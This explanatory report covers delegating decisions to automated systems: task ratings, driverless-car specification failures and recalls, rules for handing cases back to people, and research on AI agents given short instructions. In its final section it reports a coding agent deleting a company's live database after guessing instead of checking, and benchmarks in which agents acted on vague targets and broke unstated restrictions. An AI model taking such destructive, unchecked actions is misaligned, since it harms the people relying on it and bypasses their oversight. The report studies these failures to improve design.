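INSYTE describes complexity well, but it rates the system rather than the job the system takes over. Its ratings for the environment cover only what the system can perceive, so software that receives a single stream of data can score 0 for diversity, however varied the world is. A claims system that reads only the customer's form will seem to have a simpler job than the handler who visits the house. An organisation can use this limit to check for lost context by rating the environment twice, once as the person now deciding perceives it and once as the system will. A fall from 4 to 1 would be a warning that the handover leaves out a lot of context.

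The scheme has no separate rating for ambiguity. Porter and colleagues say one reason designers underspecify a system is that its goal is hard to state unambiguously, but designers also do it to save time and money, or because there are several ways to reach the same goal. A system that searches for proofs might score 5 for underspecification even though its goal is exact. A system that follows only hand-written rules scores 0, even if a programmer had to guess what a term meant.

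*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, rates the task itself, using eleven briefly defined characteristics instead of numbered levels. These include complexity, uncertainty, *contextuality* (how much history and outside information the task requires) and *subjectivity* (how far success depends on preference).

The most useful additions are *verifiability*, how easily somebody can check the result, and *reversibility*, how far somebody can undo its effects. Tomašev and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of work that an organisation can delegate even to a system it doesn't trust, because it can check the proofs automatically. They recommend stricter controls for sending an email than for drafting one, because nobody can take back a sent email.

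Their list covers more kinds of ambiguity than INSYTE does, but the nine-day leak still doesn't fit easily. The dispute is over what the policy means by "sudden", which a court could settle. Nobody disputes the facts, so there is little uncertainty, and the answer isn't a matter of taste. It therefore helps to rate ambiguity in the goal separately from missing facts and personal preference.

### Three decisions compared

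The table gives rough ratings for a typical parking penalty, a claim for water damage, and a child-protection referral in which a teacher reports a bruise on a pupil's arm.

| | Parking penalty | Insurance claim | Child-protection referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Low: place, time, permit and a few exemptions | Medium: cause, policy terms, earlier damage and repair costs | High: health, home, school, family history and how they interact |
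| Ambiguity of the facts | Low: a photograph usually settles them | Medium: an inspection may show how long the pipe leaked | High: the bruise may come from a fall or a blow |
| Ambiguity of the goal | Low, apart from terms such as "loading" | Medium: "sudden" has more than one defensible meaning | High: protecting the child may conflict with keeping the family together |
| Can somebody check the result? | Usually | Partly | Often not: nobody sees what the other decision would have led to |
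| Can somebody undo it? | Yes, with a refund | Mostly, though the family may have spent months without a kitchen | Often not |

The parking penalty is a good candidate for automation, provided drivers can appeal. The insurer could automate many claims too, once it has decided what "sudden" means.

The referral scores badly in every row. It also has no safe default, because leaving a child at home and removing her can both do serious harm. Agrawal and colleagues' argument for automating the most complex cases therefore doesn't apply.

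However, these ratings describe the whole referral, and its parts would rate differently. Finding every earlier report about the people at an address may mean searching thousands of pages held by several agencies. That is complex, but the goal is fairly exact, and a social worker can open each report to check that it concerns the right family. Software could do this part even if a person decides what should happen to the child. The social worker would still need a way to find reports the search missed, such as repeating a sample of searches by hand.

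Ratings like these indicate where a handover is likely to lose contextual understanding. They don't measure how well people make the decision now, so the organisation has to check that separately.

### Look for ambiguous terms in simple tasks

Student loans, one of Bullock's examples of automated work, can involve very little calculation. Suppose a student qualifies if her household income is below £40,000. Her parents have separated, and she splits each week equally between them. Her mother earns £25,000 and her father £50,000. She qualifies if her household is her mother's home, but not if it is her father's or both combined.

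The task is simple in that the software only has to compare two numbers, but it is ambiguous because "household" can mean different things. A programmer who uses the income of whichever parent lives at the address on the form has chosen one meaning, perhaps without noticing. The ambiguity is hard to see afterwards because the database contains a single income figure for every student. A loan officer might have phoned to ask about the family, or followed an office custom that the written rules don't mention.

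The parking penalty can also look simpler than it is. A florist stops in a loading bay, carries flowers into a hotel, and waits ten minutes for someone to sign for them. The photographs show a van with nobody near it. Deciding whether waiting for a signature counts as loading requires interpreting the rule, and a sharper photograph would not settle that question.

Even routine enquiries can involve ambiguous facts. Nzobonimpa classes chatbots and virtual assistants as simple, predictable uses of AI, and notes that local governments in the United Kingdom increasingly use them in adult social care. He argues that even simple automated services can treat people unfairly. One risk in social care is that a simple request has more than one explanation. A resident who asks to cancel her meal deliveries may have recovered from an illness, or she may have stopped eating. A virtual assistant can cancel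 the deliveries without finding out why, whereas a care worker might have asked.

An organisation can look for such problems by having several experienced people decide the same 50 cases separately, then bringing together those who disagreed. If one of them misread the file, the disagreement should disappear once a colleague points this out. If they guessed differently about a missing fact, somebody can supply it and ask them to decide again. If they still disagree, they are probably reading the goal differently, and the organisation should ask each of them what they think the rule is for.

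A random sample would miss many of the cases that matter. Fifty random cases have only about a 22% chance of including a circumstance that occurs in 0.5% of cases. A better sample includes appeals, complaints and cases that staff took to a supervisor. The group should also include someone from outside the office, such as an adviser who helps students apply for loans. Officers who have worked together for years may all read "household" the same way, and only an outsider would notice that the rule could mean something else.

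## Write the specification and find what it leaves out

The instruction "drive safely and lawfully" leaves far more to interpretation than a word like "household" in a loan rule. Automated driving is a good case for learning to find what an instruction leaves out, because engineers have worked on the problem for years and regulators publish accounts of what went wrong.

*The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) gives the example of driving from York to London. A person given this goal works out the necessary details on the way, but the designers of a driverless car have to look for them in advance.

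### Refine the instruction until it fails

One way to find the missing details is to write a rule that a programmer could implement, think of a situation where it gives a bad result, and revise the rule. In the table below, a car comes up behind a stationary vehicle on a road with one lane each way and a solid line down the middle. Each rule adds to the ones above it.

| Rule | Situation where it gives a bad result |
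|---|---|
| Stay in the lane, never cross a solid line and never hit anything | A delivery van has parked in the lane, and the car waits behind it for an hour |
| Cross the line if a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear | The van is the last vehicle in a queue at a red light |
| Cross only if the vehicle isn't waiting in traffic | The vehicle is a school bus letting children off |
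| Never pass a school bus with its red lights flashing | The bus has broken down with its lights on, and a police officer is waving cars past |

Following the law strictly can be dangerous. Burton and colleagues point out that a car that stops unexpectedly for an obstacle risks being hit from behind.

Even "clear" must be defined as a distance. Suppose that going round the van means driving 40 metres at 20 km/h, which takes 7.2 seconds. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 100 metres in that time, so there must be at least 100 metres of empty road beyond the point where the car returns to its lane. If a bend hides part of that distance, the car has no safe way past under the rule. The designers must then decide whether it should wait, edge out for a better view or ask a person. Most human drivers would edge out without ever having thought about the distance.

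The exceptions in the table depend on why the vehicle has stopped. A parked van, a van in a queue and a school bus may all leave the same gap beside them, so measuring the gap doesn't show whether to use it. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* illustrates this with two scenes that have similar amounts of free road. In one, traffic has backed up in the right-hand lane of a highway and the next lane is open. In the other, a school has just let out on one side of a street and a school bus is waiting on the other. Children may walk out between parked cars, so even the speed limit may be too fast. It also matters whether it is a school day or a holiday. According to the review, human drivers are still better at combining facts like these.

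This exercise shows which facts the exceptions depend on. Here the software has to recognise a queue, a school bus, its lights and a police officer's gesture, and the team can check whether its sensors and tests cover each one. The list of exceptions will never be complete, because there are too many rare circumstances.

### What changes when nobody can take over

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, an engineering association. At Level 3, the software drives in some conditions, such as on certain highways, but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the car must manage by itself within a limited area, including when something fails.

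The designers of a Level 3 car can include a general instruction in their specification to alert the driver whenever the software can't handle a situation. This nominally covers every situation they failed to anticipate. A car without a driver must handle those situations itself. Its parts must also be more reliable, as Burton and colleagues note, because nobody is there to switch off the automation when one breaks.

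Designers usually replace the driver with a safe state, such as stopping at the side of the road. But whether stopping is safe depends on the circumstances. It usually is on a wide hard shoulder, but not on a railway crossing.

Sometimes no option is safe, for example when a child runs out too close for the car to stop. Philosophers often discuss such cases through the trolley problem, in which a driver must choose whether to let a runaway vehicle kill five people or steer it towards one. Burton and colleagues consider the problem a poor guide to design. In practice, engineers try to avoid such situations by making the car drive cautiously. If a collision is unavoidable, they try to reduce its energy. Energy rises with the square of speed, so braking from 50 km/h to 35 km/h roughly halves it. Braking gives the car a defined response, though braking hard also endangers whoever is following.

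### State where the system may work, then look for what defeats it

Designers can shorten the list of situations by defining an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they intend the system to work. A driverless taxi's domain might be certain mapped streets, in good weather, at up to 50 km/h.

The limits help only if the car can detect when it has reached them. A map shows where the permitted streets end, but it may not show that one has flooded or that workers closed a lane this morning. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had to recall its software over both problems in 2026. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US vehicle-safety regulator, warned in one notice that the cars might slow down for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it, and in another that they might enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed.

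ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually known as ISO 21448, sets out a method for finding such problems. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, and it divides their causes in two:

- A *specification insufficiency* means that the designers failed to state the right behaviour. For example, they may have written no rule for school buses.
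- A *performance insufficiency* means that the system can't reliably do what they stated. For example, its camera may fail to pick out a bus's red lights against a low sun.

Either can go unnoticed until a *triggering condition* reveals it, such as a bus stopping with the sun directly behind it. The method is roughly as follows:

1. Describe what the car should do and the conditions in which it will do it.
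2. Identify the hazards and decide how much remaining risk is acceptable.
3. Look for insufficiencies, and for triggering conditions that could turn them into hazards.
4. Change the system, restrict what it does or give a person authority over the decision, then update the description.
5. Test the known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones.
6. Keep looking once the cars are in use.

The standard is weakest on unknown scenarios. Burton and McDermid object that it doesn't explain how to set a numerical limit on undiscovered triggering conditions. Glare on a camera is easy to anticipate, but a combination of road conditions and the software's own internal state may be almost impossible to predict. They conclude that engineers must also make the car resilient to situations nobody foresaw.

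### Learned behaviour still needs a standard to meet

A team that trains software on examples of driving still has to state what the software should do. Some security videos show human drivers passing stopped school buses alongside automated cars, according to Education Week (2026). Software that learned from ordinary traffic could pick up the same habit, and a test that compared it with ordinary traffic might count the habit as correct. The team can find the mistake only if someone has stated that the car must stop.

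*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the two older standards to AI. It adds a method for deriving safety requirements for AI components, guidance on managing their data, a model of how their errors arise, and checks that continue after release. According to its introduction, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that suit every project. Each team must therefore build its own argument, supported by evidence, that its system is safe enough.

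Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example in which software recognises stop signs. The analysis begins with how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable and how many signs the car will meet. It then considers how far away the car must start braking, and how many camera images of each sign it will have by then. This leads to three requirements:

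- The software must detect a stop sign on the car's planned path in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of it.
- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of images.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, because the position helps to show which traffic the sign applies to.

A team can test these requirements, which it could hardly do with "obey stop signs". But software can meet the numbers without doing what the team meant. Suppose the car passes 20 signs and takes the same number of images of each. The software detects 19 of the signs in every image but never detects the twentieth, which is half hidden by a branch. If the team averages across all the images, the software scores 95% and passes, yet the car drives straight through the twentieth junction. Hawkins also has the designers specify how many images of each sign the car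 needs to respond safely. Checking that number for each sign would reveal the problem.

The requirements also cover only seeing the sign, not what to do if a police officer waves the car past it. That decision belongs elsewhere in the car's specification. If separate teams test each component, every component may pass without anyone having decided what the car should do.

### What investigators found on the road

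#### A pedestrian with a bicycle

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't reliably predict her path. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

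In ISO 21448 terms, the missing provision was a specification insufficiency and the unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The missing context was that a person was crossing the road, which an attentive driver would probably have understood.

Uber relied on a test driver in the car, not on remote staff, to supply that understanding. The designers had even made the software delay emergency braking by a second to avoid braking at false alarms. But the driver had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause and criticised Uber's oversight of its drivers.

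#### A woman under the car

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and pulled over to clear the road, dragging her about 20 feet. In a recall filed the following month, Cruise acknowledged that after some collisions its cars might try to pull over when they should stay still.

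The car's response was a standard safe state and would have been sensible after a minor scrape, but it didn't account for the woman underneath. A camera on the left side had her legs in view, according to engineers Cruise later hired, but the software didn't track her. The car moved off within seconds, without waiting for a remote worker to look at the images.

A Waymo car responded more safely in a later collision. In January 2026, it hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to the NTSB, the car had been travelling at 17 mph, and it braked and stopped in its lane almost immediately. A remote worker in Michigan called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child reported minor injuries. NHTSA is investigating the collision, which happened where a careful driver might go well below the speed limit.

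#### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for such buses and then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). It had designed its software to keep cars out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In August it released a version that predicted other road users' behavior differently. This version sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind or opposite a stopped bus was delaying the bus, and drove the car on to let the bus proceed.

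Waiting for a school bus and not obstructing one are both sensible rules. They had coexisted in earlier versions without producing this behaviour, and conflicted only after engineers changed another part of the software. A team that reviewed each rule separately could easily have approved both. The rules didn't account for why the bus had stopped. Its stop arm was out, so the driver wasn't trying to go anywhere. Waymo attributed the decision to the software and did not mention any role for remote staff.

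Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA, or roughly 1.2 million miles per citation. At that rate, 100,000 miles of ordinary test driving would have had an 8% chance of producing a citation. A 95% chance would have taken about 3.6 million miles, which the fleet covered in less than two weeks. Police don't see every violation, so the behaviour was more common than the citation rate, but it was still rare enough for ordinary road tests to miss. Staging encounters with stopped buses might have revealed it much sooner, which is a good reason to search for triggering conditions deliberately.

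By 17 November, Waymo had updated all 3,067 cars so that staying stopped took priority. But the Austin school district in Texas reported five more incidents that month, after the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes another incident, on 12 January 2026, in which a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's two stop arms were still out. Anyone standing in the street would have known the answer was yes. The remote worker either lacked that context or misread it, and the NTSB has not yet established why.

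ISO 21448 covers remote assistance when it can create a hazard, so the safety analysis should include the wording of the question, the pictures on the worker's screen and the time allowed for an answer. The designers must also specify what the car should do if the answer conflicts with its own sensors. If the cameras still show a stop arm, the car should wait, because driving on could kill a child and waiting takes only a minute or so.

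In November 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the 2025 update was adequate. The investigation covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, and most of the incidents happened after the company said it had finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citation involving a school bus since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). The problem may have become rarer, but removing one cause in November 2025 did not end it.

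### Three remedies and what they cost

Burton and colleagues describe three ways to narrow the semantic gap, one for each of its causes. Each approach makes the system less useful or more expensive.

**Narrowing the domain** works quickly and doesn't require anyone to have found the exact fault. Waymo restricted freeway driving and tightened its weather limits while it worked on permanent repairs for its 2026 recalls. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo in an email whether it would also stop driving when pupils travel to and from school, as the Austin school district had requested. But passengers lose rides, often when they most want them, such as during heavy rain or the morning rush.

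A team can limit machine learning to a narrow task, such as recognising objects, and check the results against another type of sensor. It can also add a simple rule that overrides the learned software, such as never moving off while the car detects a stop arm. Cities can help by transmitting the state of traffic lights directly to cars. These measures require more components and money. Simple rules also make no allowance for exceptions, so a car with the stop-arm rule might stay behind a broken-down bus even when a police officer waves it past.

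A company can **delegate less** by keeping a driver in the car, having remote staff advise it, or making it stop whenever the situation is unclear. A driver who has to supervise gains little free time and may stop paying attention, as happened in Tempe. Ryan, Porter and colleagues add in *Evidencing responsibility for use of AI in safety critical systems* that stepping in only when the system can't cope increases the operator's mental load. Remote staff avoid the need for a driver in every car, but they depend on what the car sends them. A car that stops in every unclear situation will block traffic and frustrate its passengers.

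The choice depends on how much the team knows about the gap. If the team can name the triggering condition and the car can reliably detect it, a rule usually restricts the car least. If the car can't detect the condition but the team knows when or where it tends to occur, narrowing the domain is safer. If the team knows neither, it needs a person who can see what is happening and has time to act. Burton and colleagues expect designers to relax such restrictions as evidence accumulates, so a team should record why it imposed each one and what evidence would justify lifting it.

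### Compare the record with human drivers

Incidents show where a specification failed, but not whether the cars are more dangerous than the drivers they replace. Waymo puts its rate of injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth of the human rate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo also told Axios that its November 2025 update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, though that is a low standard. In the January incident in Austin, five other vehicles passed the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

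A 92% difference is a strong argument for letting the cars drive, despite the gaps investigators have found. Banning them for passing school buses would be perverse if the human drivers who replaced them would pass more buses and injure more pedestrians.

But crash rates miss some of what a specification leaves out. None of the violations in Waymo's recall report led to a collision, so crash figures omit them. Yet whether such a violation ends in an injury depends partly on luck. In one of the Austin cases, according to Claims Journal, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

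Deaths are too rare to show quickly whether an automated fleet is safer than human drivers. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate was lower. A software update during those miles could also change the rate. Waymo's August 2025 release, for example, changed how its cars behaved around buses.

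A bad software update can also give thousands of cars the same fault within weeks, whereas a driver who passes a school bus doesn't change how anyone else drives. Repairs spread just as fast. Waymo installed its November update across the fleet in 12 days, faster than any public campaign could change the habits of every driver in Austin.

An overall crash rate also may not show who bears the remaining risk. Pedestrians in general may be much safer while children who cross in front of school buses are not. To find out, a school district could compare how many times Waymo cars and human drivers pass a stopped bus per 1,000 encounters. The bus in the January incident had stop-arm cameras, which photograph vehicles that fail to stop. To calculate the rate, the district would also have to count the vehicles that stopped and stayed stopped.

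## Decide which cases return to a person and when the system should ask

A driverless taxi that waits behind a school bus while a remote worker looks at its pictures delays the passenger by about a minute. A nurse who phones a patient about a gap in her dispensing record may need ten minutes. Both checks are usually worthwhile, but an organisation that had to make one in every case would gain little from automation. It needs a rule for when the system should ask a question and then carry on, and when it should make a *hand-back*, returning the case to a person for decision.

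### Weigh the cost of asking against the cost of a mistake

The system should ask when

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that it has misread the case, *L* is the cost of acting on the wrong reading, and *c* is the cost of asking. Suppose the chance of a wrong reading is 10% and a question costs £10 in staff time. If a mistake would cost £400, going ahead without asking loses £40 on average, so the system should ask. If a mistake would cost £20, the average loss is only £2, and the system should go ahead.

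The system should ask when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. That threshold is 2.5% for the £400 mistake and 50% for the £20 one. If an organisation sets a single threshold for every decision, such as asking whenever confidence falls below 90%, the system will ask too often when mistakes are cheap and too rarely when they are expensive.

The rule assumes the person will answer correctly, but the remote worker in Austin wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals. If people misjudge a share *r* of the cases they receive, handing a case back is worthwhile only when (*p* − *r*) × *L* > *c*. For the £400 mistake, a person who is wrong 4% of the time saves an average of £24 per case, which justifies spending £10 to ask them. A person who is wrong 8% of the time saves only £8, which does not. People's error rates may rise from 4% towards 8% when they no longer make these decisions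 regularly.

Questions also have drawbacks beyond the time it takes to answer them. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the interruption, the delay to the work, and the loss of trust in a system that asks too much. Somebody who answers fifty questions a day will probably read the last few less carefully.

Sometimes it is better to reduce the harm a mistake would do. A clinic that can't reach a patient could renew her prescription for 30 days instead of 90 and keep trying to phone her. She wouldn't run out of tablets in the meantime, and a mistaken renewal would end sooner.

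### What a confidence score leaves out

The system's own confidence, which is the obvious way to estimate *p*, can be accurate for a group of cases without helping to find the exceptions. Suppose 100 patients request the same refill and the software has identical information about all of them. A hospital has told five of them to stop taking the drug, but neither the records nor the patients' answers show this. Software that has learned from many similar cases will be 95% confident that the refill is right for each patient, including those five.

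Suppose five of a clinic's 100 refill patients should have stopped taking the drug. If a wrong refill costs £400 and a phone call £10, the average loss from not calling is £20 per patient, so the clinic should call all 100. If a wrong refill costs £150, the average loss is £7.50, so by the same rule the clinic should call nobody, and the five patients get the drug. A nurse who remembered one of them from the ward would have caught that mistake at almost no cost.

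The score can also become outdated. If a safety warning leads hospitals to stop the drug more often, the true figure may fall to 85% while the software still reports 95%.

Even an accurate score shows only how likely the software is to be wrong, not whether a person would do better. The software may be only 60% confident about a patient because the illness is unpredictable, in which case a physician might do no better. It may be 95% confident about the woman with swollen legs, whom a physician at the bedside would almost certainly treat correctly. The organisation needs to know where people's judgement would reduce mistakes.

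### Send back the groups of cases where people help

Computer scientists tackled this problem with *learning to defer*, which David Madras and colleagues described in 2018. The software learns from past cases that record its prediction, the person's decision and the outcome. It then hands a case to the person when the person is more likely to be right, even if its own confidence is high. Because the software learns about the particular people who made those decisions, a hospital that hires new physicians, or gives existing ones a new test to use, may need to retrain it.

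In 2024, Alur and colleagues instead looked at groups of emergency-room patients that the available algorithms could not usefully tell apart, and checked whether the physicians' decisions still predicted who in each group needed hospital care.

Suppose a group contains 100 patients, 50 of whom turn out to need hospital care. An algorithm that can't tell them apart can only give each a 50% risk, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. Physicians admit 60 of the 100, including 40 of the 50 who need care. Someone who knows the physicians' decisions can put the risk at 67% for the patients they admitted and 25% for those they sent home, which reduces the error to 0.21.

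More generally, Alur and colleagues prove that using people's decisions in this way reduces the average squared error within a group by at least

4 × Cov(*Y*, *Ŷ*)² − 2*α*

where *Y* is the outcome, *Ŷ* is the person's decision, and *α* is the small amount of predictive power that the algorithms still have within the group. In the example, the covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10, so the reduction is at least 0.04 if *α* is zero. Where the covariance is close to zero, the decisions add little, and the hospital has no statistical reason to ask for them.

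The emergency-room patients formed seven such groups. For each group, the hospital could admit everyone, send everyone home, or let the physician decide, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 possible policies. The researchers tested the policies on 724 patients whose data they had not used to form the groups. The table compares two of them with leaving every decision to the physicians.

| | Physicians decide for all seven groups | Physicians decide for six groups | Physicians decide for one group |
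|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions automated | None | 7.6% | 86% |
| Admitted, of those who needed it | 99.7% | 99.7% | 97.4% |
| Admitted, of those who could have gone home | 77.0% | 77.0% | 53.6% |

The policy that leaves six groups to physicians automatically admits the patients at highest risk. Doing so changes no outcomes, because the physicians had admitted all of those patients, but it could protect a future patient from a tired physician's mistake.

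The policy that leaves only one group to physicians saves far more of their time. Among 1,000 patients like those in the study, about 42% of whom needed hospital care, it would avoid about 135 unnecessary admissions but send home about ten more people who needed to stay. The policy makes sense only if missing one of those people is less bad than about 14 unnecessary admissions, allowing for the physicians' time as well. Clinical guidelines call for algorithms to catch at least 99% of patients in danger, so Alur and colleagues warn that the policy may be unsuitable for real use.

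The physicians' knowledge seems to matter mainly in certain groups. Across all patients, adding their decisions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance. The evidence for any one policy is also weak. Only about 300 of the 724 test patients needed hospital care, so the two policies in the table differ by about seven missed patients. With 2,187 policies to choose from, some will look good by chance. A hospital should try its preferred policy on new patients before relying on it.

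It should also keep sending physicians a small random sample of the cases it automates, and have them decide before they see the software's answer. Otherwise it will have no recent human decisions in those groups, and no way to notice if physicians start to know something useful about those cases.

### Name the missing fact

Grouping cases takes thousands of past decisions with known outcomes, which a small organisation won't have. It will have to write the rules for returning cases to a person by hand. The tempting rule, "send complex cases to a person", leaves out what counts as complex and what the person should look for.

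*Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* addresses this runtime-value gap by naming the fact missing from the case at hand. In its example, a company's software expresses sympathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. One customer disputing a price keeps asking how much he will get back, and he gets angrier when the software responds with more sympathy. The right response depends on whether he wants to be heard or wants a figure, which the paper calls his "need type". The rule for returning cases to a person then becomes "Escalate when the customer's need type cannot be reliably determined."

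An employee who receives this case knows what to find out. Often the software can ask the customer what he wants instead of sending the case to an employee. The paper recommends looking up the missing fact, measuring it or asking for it where possible, and handing the case back to a person only if none of these gives a reliable answer.

To find out which facts to name, staff compare a case where the usual rule worked with a similar one where it failed, and look for the difference that explains the failure. If the cases differ in several ways, staff look for more pairs in which those differences occur separately. The table applies this method to refills, insurance claims and student loans.

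| Vague rule | Rule that names what is missing | Who or what could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Send complex refills to a physician | Send back a refill if the patient's answers don't explain a gap in her dispensing record | A call to the patient or the hospital |
| Send difficult water claims to a handler | Send back a claim if nobody has established how long the pipe leaked | An inspection |
| Send unusual loan applications to an officer | Send back an application if the student lives in two homes | Whoever has authority to define "household" |

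The loan application includes the necessary facts, but the specification doesn't define "household." The office should decide once what the word means and add the definition to the specification.

The paper predicts that rules of this kind will reduce both missed and unnecessary hand-backs. This is plausible but untested. The obvious weakness is that the rules can cover only facts somebody has thought of.

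According to the paper, if *T* cases in a row reveal no new factor, the organisation can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/*T* of cases would reveal one. After 300 such cases, the limit is 1%, which could still mean 100 cases a year for a service that handles 10,000. The estimate assumes that the cases are a random sample and that staff report what goes wrong. If staff expect to be blamed for mistakes, they will stop reporting them, and new factors will go unrecorded. Patients, customers and staff therefore need a way to send a case to a person even when no rule requires it.

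### AI agents with short instructions

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands or sending messages. People often give agents short instructions, such as "clear out the old test data". A colleague would know which data the team still uses and whom to ask about the rest, but an agent has to work this out from the information it can see, ask someone, or guess.

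#### A guess that deleted a company's database

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was reportedly working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Coding Agents Are Guessing*). It tried to fix a problem with its login credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume also held the live data and recent backups (The Verge, *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*). The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage (Computing, *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*), though the company eventually recovered its data.

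Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* reports that the agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, later wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but this one fits the events. The agent could have asked whether anything else used the volume. If the loss would have cost the company $100,000 and asking would have cost $2, the agent should have asked unless it was more than 99.998% sure that nothing else did.

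Jer Crane, the startup's founder, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single command delete the volume without confirmation, and it kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. Separate backups would have made the mistake much less damaging. A confirmation step would have referred the deletion to a person even though the agent didn't.

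#### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex goals as on the simplest. Cosmic's *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a software company's summary of the study, reports that on the most complex goals the agent asked in 16.4% of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1%. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.

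The most common reason Anthropic lists for these stops, at 35%, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. When people interrupted the agent, 32% of the time it was to supply missing technical context or to correct it. In those cases the user noticed that the agent had carried on without something the user knew, but the study can't include cases where nobody noticed.

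The figures suggest that the agent can detect its own uncertainty to some extent, but they don't show that it asks at the right times. Anthropic cautions that some questions may be unnecessary and that product features may affect how often the agent stops. Claude also did the classifying, and the sessions were mostly about programming.

The study also sorted goals by complexity, not ambiguity, so it doesn't show how often the agent asks about a simple but ambiguous instruction, such as "delete the old branch" in a project with three old branches.

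#### Tests with information removed

Controlled tests can show whether an agent notices missing information, because the researchers know what they left out. Pu and colleagues describe two such tests from 2025. *QuestBench* gives a model reasoning problems with exactly one missing fact and checks whether the model asks for it. In *UserBench*, simulated users start with an unclear goal and reveal their preferences gradually.

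Pu and colleagues tested longer tasks. They removed details from instructions that agents could otherwise follow, then let the agents question a simulated user who knew the missing details. One set had 100 tasks that require outside tools, and a task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 with full instructions. With details missing, it solved 47% without asking and 78% when it could ask.

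Asking more often didn't always help more. On these tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 73%, but both had success rates 32 percentage points higher than without asking. On a set of programming tasks, Gemini 3 Flash never asked, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%.

Agents also need to ask more readily when a mistake would do more damage. Ji and colleagues tested this with 69 software maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files or restarting a service. They gave each task 32 wordings that varied how clearly the instruction stated the action and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. They also turned off the usual requests for confirmation.

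The agents mostly ignored the potential damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs when a mistake would stay contained and 64.0% when it would affect shared or live systems. They asked more often when the target was unclear, probably because a question like "which branch do you mean?" is easy to think of. But when they acted on the vaguest descriptions of the target, they did the right thing and nothing more only 8.6% of the time, compared with 67.9% when the instruction named it exactly. Depending on the agent, 56% to 68% of the runs in which it acted affected the wrong thing or went further than necessary.

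These agents ran on fairly small models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, in simplified environments. The results are a warning about agents that work without confirmation, but they don't predict how often accidents happen in companies.

Restrictions that nobody mentions are the hardest for a system to ask about. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 48 tasks with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and four harnesses, the software that supplies a model with information and runs its commands. With full instructions, the agents finished the work and obeyed the restrictions in 76.5% of runs. When the researchers left the restrictions out of the instructions, the agents finished the work about as often, but every run that finished broke a restriction.

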